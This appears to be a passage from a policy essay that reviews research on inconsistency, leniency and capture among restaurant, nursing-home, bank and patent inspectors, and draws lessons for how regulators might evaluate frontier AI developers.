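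In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) found that new restaurant inspectors in Florida reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than their predecessors had reported on their second visits. The comparison accounts for some inspectors being stricter than others. If restaurants had simply fixed the problems found on the first visit, the new inspectors should have seen those improvements too. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay more attention on a first visit than on later ones.

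Their simulations suggest that rotation and training could change what inspectors report. The effect of rotation comes from the newcomer's attention, so it presumably fades once the newcomer becomes a regular visitor. Rotation could also slow AI evaluation. A new food inspector already knows how a kitchen works, but someone new to a frontier developer may need weeks to understand its models and internal tools. An agency could keep the experienced evaluator and have an outsider examine part of the same model, which would preserve some of the knowledge and still provide a fresh look.

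Familiarity also matters for the theory in a way that Lipsky's account of overwork does not cover. An inspector who has twice found a storeroom clean has an honest reason to expect it to be clean again, so the drop in both restaurant studies can be explained without friendship or favours. Leniency toward a familiar company could therefore begin well before regulatory capture.

### Grades that nearly everyone gets

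Many American cities turn inspection results into a letter grade that restaurants must post at the door, which makes some violations matter far more than others. A citation that lowers a restaurant's grade from an A to a B may drive away customers and lead to an argument with the owner, while the same citation leaves the grade unchanged if the restaurant's score is in the middle of a grade band.

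In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. The high grades alone do not prove that inspectors were lenient, since nearly every restaurant might have been clean.

Researchers can look for signs of omitted violations in the scores near a grade boundary. Suppose a restaurant loses its A at 14 penalty points. Kitchens have only rough control over their totals, so even-handed scoring should produce about as many 14s as 13s. Far more 13s than 14s would suggest that inspectors were leaving out a point or two when that would save the A. The economist Makofske estimated such omissions directly in one inspection programme and found that, before 2013, inspectors under-reported violations of good practice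 when those violations were likely to affect a letter grade, by 31 to 90 percent in some cases. These are the largest gaps in any of the restaurant studies, and they arose where the inspector could foresee exactly how a citation would affect the grade.

In New York, Ho found little consistency between inspections, and a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. By the distinction drawn in the compliance officers' case, San Diego's results look more like systematic leniency and New York's more like random disagreement, although both cities used grades to give diners the same information. New York's grading, which began in 2010, also drew inspectors away from more serious hazards to resolve disputes over grades. Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness from the grading.

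Developers' safety frameworks contain similar thresholds. A developer may promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, so an evaluator whose result falls near that level knows that one more successful attempt by the model could delay a release. To detect whether an evaluator had adjusted a result to stay below the threshold, a regulator would have to compare the evaluator's report with the raw test results in each case, because there are too few frontier models to reveal a cluster of scores just under it.

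### Better premises or less looking

All these studies count what inspectors wrote down, so a fall in citations may mean that the premises improved or that the inspector looked less hard. The studies are persuasive to the extent that they rule out one of these explanations.

Makofske studied more than six years of inspection data from sites that house several food establishments, which an inspector covers in a single visit. The inspector surprises the first establishment, but the others have probably heard about the visit by the time the inspector reaches them. Establishments received 21 percent more penalty points and 31 percent more citations for critical violations when they were inspected first than the same establishments did when they were inspected later.

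Makofske's explanation, that the later establishments had time to clean up, probably accounts for most of the 21 percent gap. Tiredness would produce the same pattern, since the inspector is freshest at the first stop, but at the rate Ibanez and Toffel estimated, a gap that large would require about five hours of earlier inspecting. Advance warning may also explain a little of what Ibanez and Toffel attribute to tiredness, because their inspectors grouped visits by location to save travel, and a restaurant owner who has just had an inspection can telephone the owner next door.

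The opposite happened in Florida, where recorded violations rose because the state gave inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 violations they might check for. Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* used records from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that the device led inspectors to detect 11 percent more violations. Someone who saw only the annual totals might have thought Florida's kitchens were getting dirtier.

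The device also shows that automated systems don't necessarily take discretion away from inspectors. It prompted them to look for more things, but they still did the looking themselves. The Belgian food inspectors' checklist, by contrast, left the decision to back-office staff. Like the Florida device, an AI evaluator's software could list dangers that the evaluator might otherwise forget to test for.

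Consistent records can also mislead. Hirata (2016), in *Regulatory Ambiguity*, surveyed and interviewed Japanese officials who enforce vague rules on soil and groundwater pollution. Local offices often asked their peers how to read a clause, and offices in the same meeting group came to share an interpretation. But some groups enforced the law more strictly than others. An analyst with records from only one group would see uniform decisions and no sign that other offices read the same words differently. This supports the prediction that AI regulators and audit firms will diverge in the same way.

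Some shortcuts leave no trace in this kind of data. An inspector who checks the temperature log but never opens the refrigerator files the same form as one who checks both, and so does an inspector who makes up the reading. Counting AI enforcers' findings therefore cannot test the prediction that they will examine documents more closely than practice, even if they publish every finding.

Detecting those shortcuts requires a second inspection of the premises before they change. In a trial in King County, Washington, for example, pairs of inspectors independently scored the same restaurants. A kitchen changes by the next morning, but an AI developer can preserve the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, along with the test logs. A back-check months later could then examine the same version, provided the law or the contract obliges the developer to keep it.

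## How far inspectors disagree, and whether peer review and checklists help

When two inspectors score the same kitchen at the same time, any difference between their reports comes from the inspectors. How large that difference looks depends on the measure researchers use, and the most obvious one can make poor agreement look good.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two people reach the same decision. Suppose two compliance officers read the logs of the same 100 events and decide separately which ones to report:

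| | Officer B reports | Officer B does not report |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A reports | 2 | 5 |
| Officer A does not report | 5 | 88 |

The two officers agree on 90 of the 100 events, so raw agreement is 90 percent. But 88 of those 90 are events that neither would report. Of the 12 events that at least one officer would report, they agree on two.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

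κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each officer reported as many events as before but picked them at random. Each officer reports 7 percent of events. By chance, both would report an event 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5 percent of the time, and neither would report it 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5 percent of the time, so pₑ is about 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so these officers' agreement is poor.

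If each officer had reported half the events and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.8. Kappa therefore depends on how common reportable events are as well as on how well the officers agree, and it tends to be low when findings are rare. Readers can learn more from the four counts in the table than from either summary figure, whether the raters are scoring restaurants or sorting the AI Act's duties into categories.

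Kappa is no better than raw agreement at detecting leniency that both officers share. If neither reports anything, raw agreement is 100 percent and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), a study of nursing-home inspection, compares this kind of error to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long and so gives consistent but wrong measurements.

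*The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors* (Tuijn, 2014) found that Dutch inspectors differed systematically in how they judged similar institutions. The inspectors also tended to judge institutions more positively than their own inspectorate's standards allowed.

When no two officials have judged the same case, researchers can estimate disagreement by comparing how often each official reaches a given decision, provided their cases are similar on average. For example, New York's immigration judges received asylum cases without regard to merit, but the share each judge granted ranged from 6 to 91 percent, according to figures that Ho cites. This method needs many cases per official. Evaluators of frontier AI models will have only a few, so measuring their disagreement will usually require two people to judge the same case.

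### The King County trial

King County, which includes Seattle, has about 11,000 food businesses. In 2013, some 2,000 residents petitioned for a better rating system, with ratings visible at the restaurant door. Restaurant owners and inspectors both worried that a rating would depend on who did the inspection. One owner of a fast-food chain had noticed that branches got sharply different scores even though they all followed the same safety protocol.

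Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work*, describes the randomised trial that followed. The county assigned half its food inspectors to a peer-review programme and left the rest to work as before. For sixteen weeks, inspectors in the programme spent one day a week in the field with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and discussed the differences. The project team used these results to identify the most confusing parts of the health code, which the group worked through in weekly meetings, sometimes with photographs from the field.

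*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the two inspectors cited major code items differently in about 60 percent of paired inspections. The share of individual items they disagreed on could be much lower. Suppose a form has 25 major items and two inspectors agree on each one 96.5 percent of the time. If their disagreements on different items are unrelated, they will still differ somewhere on the form in 59 percent of visits. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't show that inspectors were close to guessing, and nobody could convert it into a kappa without the item-by-item counts. The disagreement still matters to a restaurant, because its rating may depend on one item.

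Inspectors sometimes disagreed about how to apply the code rather than about what was dangerous. Ho and Elias say that inspectors cited different items even when they agreed on the food risks. In one Seattle restaurant, two inspectors watched someone make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite a violation.

Ho measured the programme's effect by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that the two groups had carried out independently. Leaving out the joint visits was sensible, since most people are more careful with a colleague watching. Peer review led inspectors to record 17 to 19 percent more violations. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the gap between lenient and strict inspectors narrowed.

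The evidence that inspectors became more consistent is weaker than the evidence that they cited more violations. Ho writes that variability "appeared" to fall, and Ho and Elias acknowledge that a substantial amount remained. The trial was also smaller than the number of inspections suggests, because the county randomised inspectors, not restaurants. The county had nearly 40 food inspectors in 2005. If it had about as many in 2014, each group had about 20, and a few unusual inspectors could have influenced the result. Ho and Elias were also evaluating a programme they had led together.

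The trial cannot show which part of the programme worked. Inspectors in the peer-review group had paired visits, weekly meetings and new guidance on the items that caused confusion, while the others had none of these. An agency that copied only the paired visits might get a smaller effect.

### What it cost and whether it lasted

Ho and Elias don't report a monetary cost, but most of the expense must have been inspectors' time. If a pair covers as many restaurants in a day as one inspector working alone, each participant gave up half a day of inspections a week, or about a tenth of the total, plus the time spent in meetings. The county later extended peer review to all its food inspectors in a lighter, permanent programme that runs monthly or bimonthly. Managers use the reports to decide what to cover in training.

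That extension also ended the experiment, because the control group joined the programme and there was no longer a comparison group. It is unknown whether the gain lasted beyond the sixteen weeks, or whether occasional joint visits are enough to sustain it.

Peer review was already routine when the county later began posting restaurant ratings, but inspectors then cited fewer critical violations. Independent contractors, who observed kitchens without giving the operators a report, saw no appreciable change in risky practices, so the inspectors had probably become less willing to write violations down. Peer review evidently did not protect them from the pressure to inflate grades that Ho had found in other cities.

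The county designed its ratings partly to account for the inconsistency that remained. It ranks each restaurant against others in the same ZIP code, which mostly have the same inspector. A strict inspector therefore lowers all the scores in an area without changing their order. The rating also averages four routine inspections, so a single odd visit counts for less. An AI regulator that oversees only a handful of developers would struggle to rank them this way, but it could still base each decision on more than one evaluation.

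### Whether the extra citations were right

More citations mean better inspection only if the extra violations were real, but nobody checked the solo inspections against an independent record of the same kitchens. An inspector who spends a day each week with stricter colleagues may learn to notice more, or may start citing borderline conditions to fit in. Either change would raise the number of citations and make inspectors more consistent with one another.

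Better detection is the likelier explanation, because the county's inspectors had been missing or ignoring many violations. *Do Checklists Make a Difference*, by Ho, Sherman and Wyman, reports that county inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3 percent of inspections, while federal inspectors observed them in 76 percent of visits. The two figures come from separate programmes, but differences between restaurants can hardly explain so large a gap. An 18 percent rise, as in the trial, would only bring the county's 3 percent rate to about 3.5 percent.

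Inspectors' comments on the trial also suggest that they learned something from it. One inspector, with 18 years' experience, habitually asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers, and three colleagues said they had picked up the habit. A slicer that was spotless on the outside but dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak the year before. Another inspector, after more than seven years on the staff, discovered during the programme that someone he had seen around the office was also a food inspector. The peer accountability that Zacka and Piore describe depends on colleagues knowing how the others decide, and in King County many apparently did not know this.

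Peer review may work less well in more technical fields. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tried a version of it at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant an application at the first decision. But the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than earlier writing had suggested. The time needed for a competent second opinion in AI evaluation is probably closer to that in patent examination than in restaurant inspection.

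Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed the evidence on seven ways to improve officials' decisions and make them more consistent. They concluded that continuous methods such as peer review and monitoring had done better than audits and appeals, which come after the decision. They also found few rigorous studies, and their conclusion about peer review relies heavily on the King County trial, since Ho calls it the first empirical study of peer review as a way of governing. The finding on audits is still a warning for AI regulation, because a yearly audit of a developer examines decisions that its compliance officers made months earlier, when a colleague's question might have changed them.

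### The checklist that changed almost nothing

A checklist costs almost nothing to use, unlike peer review, which takes a lot of staff time. The surgeon Atul Gawande argued in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009) that checklists could improve complex decisions in almost any field, and legal scholars proposed them for police, prosecutors and judges. Researchers were able to test the idea on inspectors because of an administrative accident in King County.

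Before 2005, the county's inspectors wrote down whatever violations they noticed on a blank part of the form. That year, the county adopted a new health code with a new form. The form had roughly 50 items, about half of them critical, and inspectors now had to mark each critical item "IN" or "OUT" of compliance. They still relied on memory for the noncritical items.

Ho and colleagues identified 15 violations whose meaning had not changed in the revision and examined how 37 inspectors scored them in 95,087 inspections between 2001 and 2009. They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how scoring changed after 2005 for critical and noncritical items. Cleaner kitchens or stricter managers should have affected both kinds of item, so only a change confined to the critical items would suggest that the checklist was the cause.

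Citation rates changed little after the checklist was revised. Inspectors cited the average critical item in 1.2 percent of inspections before the revision and 1.1 percent after it, and the average noncritical item in 4.4 percent before and 4.2 percent after. For the median item, the estimated effect of the checklist on the chance of a citation lies between −1.3 and 0.7 percent. Inspectors also did not become more consistent with one another.

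Ho and colleagues say this rules out a substantial benefit, but critical citations were so rare that a small change in percentage points could be a large proportional one. Their main regression has a coefficient of −0.01 and a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with a change in critical citations between a 14 percent fall and a 13 percent rise. The upper end is close to the 11 percent increase that Jin and Lee attributed to Florida's handheld device, so the two studies may not conflict. The device also prompted inspectors about far more violations than the King County form, which listed a couple of dozen items that experienced inspectors already knew.

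The way the new form classified and ordered items did affect citations. The county moved one requirement, that all employees have food safety training, from the noncritical group to the critical one and placed it second on the form, without changing the requirement itself. The share of inspections in which inspectors cited it rose from 7.5 percent to 11 percent. The item was also added to the checklist, which could have contributed to the increase, but the checklist had no detectable effect on the other items. Inspectors seem to have responded to the signal that the item was important. The evidence that such training improves kitchen hygiene is mixed, so the extra attention may have drawn inspectors away from more serious hazards.

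### Why surgeons reported better results

In the best-known study of surgical checklists, the complication rate at eight hospitals fell from 11 to 7 percent. Ho and colleagues give several reasons why this does not contradict their result. The organisers chose the eight from dozens of applicants, and a hospital that applies to a safety programme may already be trying to improve. The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group. The hospitals' staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

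Besides changing their paperwork, hospital leaders gave presentations to surgeons and nurses and showed them data on their own failures, and some hospitals stocked more antibiotics in operating rooms. A surgical checklist can also give a nurse the authority to stop a surgeon who has skipped a step, whereas a food inspector works alone, so a checklist can serve only as a reminder.

Better-designed medical studies have mixed results. Of the outcomes Ho and colleagues collected from randomised trials, 11 favoured checklists, nine showed no significant effect and one was negative. They found no published measurement of checklists' effect in aviation, although advocates constantly cite aviation. One popular figure, a 46 percent reduction in errors, comes from an unpublished Boeing simulation that compared electronic checklists with paper ones and counted mistakes in completing them.

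The King County result qualifies the prediction that standard tools will reduce disagreement among AI evaluators. The prediction should still hold for a test suite that is scored automatically. But if a form reminds evaluators to consider whether cybersecurity is "adequate", they must still decide what adequate means, and they may disagree as much as before.

### Thirty-one standards against a thousand rules

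Regulators can also try to reduce disagreement by writing more precise rules. When Braithwaite and Braithwaite began comparing nursing-home inspection in several countries in 1987, they expected precision to help. Australia had just adopted 31 broad standards, which required homes, for example, to respect residents' dignity and provide a "homelike environment". The Braithwaites doubted that anyone could apply these standards reliably, and American regulators were aghast at the wording. Most American inspectors checked homes against more than a thousand federal and state regulations.

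To test the Australian standards, the Braithwaites sent one of two experienced nurses into each of a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, at the same time as the government's team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without discussing the standards during the visit. The nurse and the team gave "homelike environment" the same rating in 88 percent of homes, and in 94 percent after comparing notes. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score was 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

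American studies had produced much lower figures:

| Study | Time between the two visits | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, "homelike environment" standard | None | Homes that got the same rating from both sides | 88% |
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | 30.5 days on average | Deficiencies that both teams cited, out of 437 | 8% |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day | The first team's citations that the second team repeated | 25% |
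| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | None | Deficiencies that both teams cited | 58% |

Braithwaite and Braithwaite explain the gap from their fieldwork, which covered 103 inspections in the two countries. No one can keep a thousand rules in mind, so American inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong with a home and then searched for regulations to cite. The same fault could produce one citation, three or none, depending on how hard they searched. They marked all the remaining rules as met without considering them. One inspector from the Midwest said that the staff used about 10 percent of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others. Adding rules had given inspectors more discretion because they had more rules to choose from.

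Australian teams could discuss every standard in turn. They listed the good and bad points under each one, went back for more evidence if they had too little, and explained their ratings to the home's managers.

Detailed instructions on how to gather evidence also caused problems. In New York, one surveyor followed the instructions and judged the treatment of a bedsore from the patient's chart. Another watched staff give care and saw that the sore was getting worse, but the state's evaluators counted the second surveyor as wrong. Homes also learned to exploit the instructions. If inspectors counted the residents at an activity, staff could wheel in sleeping ones. An AI developer that knows exactly which tests an evaluator will run could similarly prepare its model for them.

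### How far the nursing-home result can be trusted

Raters could agree often simply because homes pass nearly every standard. If two raters each mark a standard as met in 90 percent of homes, both will do so in 81 percent by chance alone. The Braithwaites largely answer this objection for Australia by reporting that, on 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed, and that raters agreed about failures as readily as about passes.

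But it doesn't make the Australian and American percentages comparable. The Australian figure counts every matching rating, including passes, while the American ones count only citations. For the two compliance officers at the start of this section, the same set of decisions gives 90 percent agreement by the Australian method and 17 percent, or two events out of 12, by the Wisconsin method. Some of the gap between the countries must come from this difference in counting, though the published percentages don't show how much.

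The time between visits may explain more of the disagreement, since the best American result came from teams that visited together. But homes usually fix faults after an inspection, which should leave fewer for a second team to find, yet in both Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found many more than the first. A federal memorandum on the Wisconsin visits concluded that most of the faults on the second list were already there during the first visit.

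The countries also differed in ways unrelated to the wording of their rules. Australian homes were small, with a median of 38 beds, and 93 percent of their directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. Few of these homes went to court. The Braithwaites also suspected serious inconsistency between Australian states, a pattern Hirata later found among groups of Japanese pollution officials.

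Research within the United States avoids most of these differences. In a Wisconsin project, five two-person teams each rated nine homes on just 11 criteria and reached a reliability of 0.78. This supports the claim that people can judge a home's quality consistently when they have few things to judge, although nine homes is a small sample. In a later phase of the project, ratings on this short list had almost no relation to the number of citations that government inspectors issued.

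Precise rules do sometimes produce consistency. Ho and Sherman point to evidence that rules reduced the differences between judges in criminal sentencing. Perhaps the number of rules matters more than their precision. A judge sentences one offender at a time, and lawyers on both sides point out the relevant provisions, while a nursing-home inspector has to remember them unaided.

The vagueness of AI safety law may therefore do less damage than it seems likely to. Evaluators could learn to apply a phrase like "adequate level" of cybersecurity consistently if they had only a few such phrases to consider and had to discuss each one and give reasons. But Australian inspectors could settle many arguments by asking residents whether they liked the food or had enough privacy, and evaluators have no comparable group to ask whether an incident "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

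### What guidance and training achieve

Most agencies respond to inconsistency with guidance and courses. Britain's Food Standards Agency had provided both for years before it commissioned a research programme on how consistently officials enforce food law. Etienne (2015) introduces the programme in *Studying consistency in regulatory work* and acknowledges that nobody had evaluated the earlier guidance and courses. The agency also had no clear baseline, so it could not tell whether its officers had become more consistent.

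Deciding what to count as inconsistency was part of the difficulty. Local authorities carry out most British food inspections, and the agency allows them to try different approaches. Etienne therefore defines inconsistency as variation that can't be justified by real differences between businesses or by a "rational use of discretion". A council may issue few formal notices because it is lax or because it is unusually good at persuading restaurants to improve, and the totals don't show which.

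The programme combined three studies to avoid this problem. In one, environmental health officers judged the same case under controlled conditions. Another used statistics to find local authorities whose scores or use of enforcement powers differed from what their mix of businesses would predict. Researchers then approached these outliers to learn how they worked, using a list of thirteen organisational factors to explore, according to the Food Standards Agency. This approach can locate the sources of inconsistency, but measuring the effect of a course or guidance note would require comparing officers who received it with similar officers who did not.

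King County's trial had such a comparison but combined the training with joint visits. New York's DIGIT could test training alone while it is still hiring. It could give all new reviewers the same set of incident files, train a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and then test everyone on a second set of files. The obstacle may be more legal than practical. Braithwaite and Braithwaite found hardly any reliability studies of inspectors in any country, and one reason they give is that agencies fear giving defence lawyers proof that their judgements are arbitrary. An agency that expects to face a frontier developer's lawyers in court has more reason than most to avoid such a study.

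## How bank examiners treat powerful banks

Large banks resemble frontier AI developers more closely than restaurants or nursing homes do. Like those developers, they have more money and inside knowledge than the officials who oversee them, and they also hire many former officials. Bank examiners must also judge things they can't measure with an instrument, such as whether managers understand the risks they are taking. Researchers have therefore worried less about random disagreement among examiners than about capture, in which examiners come to serve the interests of the banks they supervise.

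### Four routes to capture

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in a 1971 article, arguing that an industry usually acquires regulation and benefits most from it. (Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.) The first route to capture is material reward. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign money and jobs after politics among the rewards an industry can offer. A few large firms can organise to provide these more easily than millions of customers who each have little at stake. Stigler was mainly explaining who obtains favourable rules, but money can affect enforcement too. For example, an agency funded by fees from banks may hesitate to drive one away.

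An examiner may also go easy on a bank that could later become an employer, even if nobody proposes a deal. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) contrasts this with bribery, which requires an explicit agreement that a whistleblower can expose. Examiners can learn what the industry rewards by watching where their former colleagues went to work.

Officials may also depend on the company for information they cannot check. An examiner can then reach the company's preferred conclusion in good faith. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a related problem that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture", in which companies flood an agency with complex material that the law requires it to consider.

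Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which officials are more likely to adopt a view if it comes from people they see as like themselves, look up to, or know socially. A bank's lawyer, for example, may have attended the same law school as the official, earn several times as much, and have children at the same school as the official's.

Kwak supports this with laboratory and field experiments. Officers in a Swiss military training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players the organisers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. None of the participants was regulating anyone, so the experiments show that such biases exist but not how much they affect supervision. The most direct evidence is an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer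 protection agency visited a large bank. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and named the agency that already supervised the bank.

### What would tell the routes apart

Leniency alone does not prove capture. An examiner may be lenient because the accounts are hard to understand, or because closing a bank would leave a town without its main lender. People also disagree about what the public interest requires. In the 1990s, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. While the case was in court, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest and so exempted the bank from California's limits. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC. Kwak acknowledges a plausible case that freeing banks from fifty sets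 of state limits lowers the cost of credit, so the rule may have served borrowers as well as Citibank.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observe that much of the older research only correlated agencies' decisions with what industry wanted. More useful evidence would show where leniency is greatest and what reduces it:

| Route | Where leniency should be greatest | What should reduce it |
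|---|---|---|
| Material reward | Toward companies that contribute most to the agency's budget or its political masters | Funding that no single company can withdraw |
| Future jobs | Toward companies that are hiring people like the examiner | A longer wait before an examiner can join the company |
| Dependence on information | On questions that only the company's data can answer | Direct access to records and systems |
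| Cultural capture | Among examiners who share the staff's background or have worked beside them longest | Rotation, or a colleague with no ties to the company |

The routes are hard to separate, partly because an examiner who has spent ten years at one bank may fit three of these rows at once. Kwak thinks it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe.

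Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, measured the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct ones that could count as regulatory capture: identification with the industry, sympathy with homes' problems in meeting standards, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Those who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and sympathise with its problems.

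Yet neither these attitudes nor inspectors' career histories explained much about how tough their enforcement was. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on an inspector's character or past, and that restricting moves to and from the industry is a flawed remedy. The relationship may be weak partly because inspectors rated homes in teams, so a colleague could have restrained one who was inclined to be soft. That would also support changing the situation instead of screening people. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency, which resembles what Lipsky observed about idealistic teachers and lawyers.

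### Two supervisors at the same bank

Comparing the ratings that two bank regulators give usually reveals little about how strict each regulator is, because American banks can choose their regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, moved to a different federal agency in 2007 after its previous supervisors began examining its property appraisals more closely. If one regulator's banks have better ratings, the regulator may be lenient or its banks may be sounder.

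*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rule that Congress introduced to reduce paperwork. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining most small state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months. The federal regulator is the Federal Reserve for banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for the rest. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, covering the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

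A single bank might get a worse rating from the federal examiner because it had deteriorated since the state's visit. But the schedule does not depend on the bank's health, so there is no reason for thousands of banks to be weaker whenever federal examiners arrive. A consistent difference between the two sets of ratings must therefore come from the supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues compared each bank with itself from 1996 to 2010 and counted who had made each change in rating:

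| Federal partner | Downgrades by federal examiners | Downgrades by state examiners | Upgrades by federal examiners | Upgrades by state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| FDIC | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| Both combined | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

The study describes federal supervisors as downgrading banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, but the combined figures give a ratio of about 1.6. The gap was much larger at banks that the Federal Reserve supervised. Most examinations left the rating unchanged. After a bank's first federal examination, downgrades exceeded upgrades by about 7 percentage points, and at the next state examination, upgrades exceeded downgrades by about 5 points.

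The gap was widest for the quality of management, the part of the rating that leaves examiners the most discretion. A similar gap could appear under AI rules that also call for judgements about how well a company manages a risk, such as the duty to carry out tests "reflecting the state of the art".

Banks also reported more capital, more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision, while their lending grew at the same pace. Some started adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before the federal examiners were due. This preparation would have improved their federal ratings, so the true gap between the supervisors' ratings may be larger than the measured one.

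### Whether the leniency did harm

A stricter rating is not necessarily more accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks to find out whether the states were too soft. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40 percent larger in states whose bank failure rate was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher. Banks in states with wider gaps also repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis.

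Local slumps could explain these correlations across states. Slumps make banks fail, and state examiners were more lenient during them, so failures and leniency could rise together without one causing the other. The evidence on individual banks is better. A one-standard-deviation increase in how much harsher federal ratings had been than state ratings was associated with a 40 percent higher chance that the bank would later become a "problem bank". That held after the researchers accounted for the bank's average past rating and for how much the two supervisors disagreed in either direction.

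However, a problem bank is by definition one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5. Federal examiners who were already harsh on a bank may have become harsher still, so the result partly reflects earlier ratings predicting later ones. The findings fit the view that state leniency delayed repairs, but they do not show how many failures stricter state examiners would have prevented.

### Why the state examiners were softer

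The gap between federal and state ratings depended most on local economic conditions. It was about 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent wider with a similar fall in house-price growth. Agarwal and colleagues infer that state officials wanted to protect local jobs and lending, even though weak banks most needed intervention at those times.

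Whether that counts as capture depends on whose interests the examiner had in mind. A state official who spares a bank to save jobs helps the bank, but may be thinking of its borrowers. AI enforcement faces a similar risk, even if officials neither want a job at a developer nor like its staff. A government that depends on a local AI industry for tax revenue and employment may be most reluctant to impose the penalties that would do the most damage.

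Lack of skill was also part of the explanation. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank made no consistent difference. This suggests that an AI regulator may improve its judgements more by training and keeping its existing staff than by hiring more people, although the study only compared states and did not test a training programme.

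Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption, including revolving doors, as an explanation for examiners' leniency. General measures of corruption in a state did not predict how lenient its examiners were. The researchers also used career histories from a networking website to calculate the share of examiners in each state who had later moved to the financial sector. States with more of these moves were stricter, the opposite of what would be expected if the hope of such jobs made examiners lenient. The researchers took frequent moves as a sign that those states employed better examiners.

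Fees are harder to dismiss as an explanation for state regulators' leniency. State regulators charge banks a fee that rises with the bank's size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for examinations, and state regulators were more lenient toward larger banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues treated this pattern as suggestive evidence of capture. By 2013 they were more cautious, because large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand, either of which could explain the leniency.

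New York's DIGIT will also be funded by the companies it oversees, but a developer has less power over it than a bank has over a state regulator. A bank can switch to a federal charter and pay its fees to a federal regulator instead, while a developer can't change regulators and keep offering its models in New York.

### What other studies of the revolving door found

A state's average strictness can hide an examiner's leniency toward a particular bank. Suppose banks most want to hire strict examiners, but each examiner becomes a little gentler toward the bank where they hope to work. States where many examiners leave for industry would still look strict on average. Testing for favours requires data on how each official treats each company.

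*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) uses such data from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other prospective employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, as the future-jobs explanation predicts. The extra patents were broader, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests that the examiners were not simply recognising better inventions.

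Federal employees whose base salary passes a threshold face restrictions on the jobs they can take after leaving government. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found unusually many earning just below the threshold. The clustering was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials apparently give up pay to keep outside jobs open to them, though this does not show that they do companies favours.

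Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the research, reports the same researchers' estimate that removing all the restrictions would increase regulators' leniency by almost 3 percent. They also estimated that tightening the restrictions would reduce the supply of labour to government by only 0.14 percent. If those estimates are right, the restrictions make regulators slightly less lenient and have little effect on the supply of labour. But the estimates cover the whole federal government, and AI agencies compete for a few specialists whose outside offers are unusually generous.

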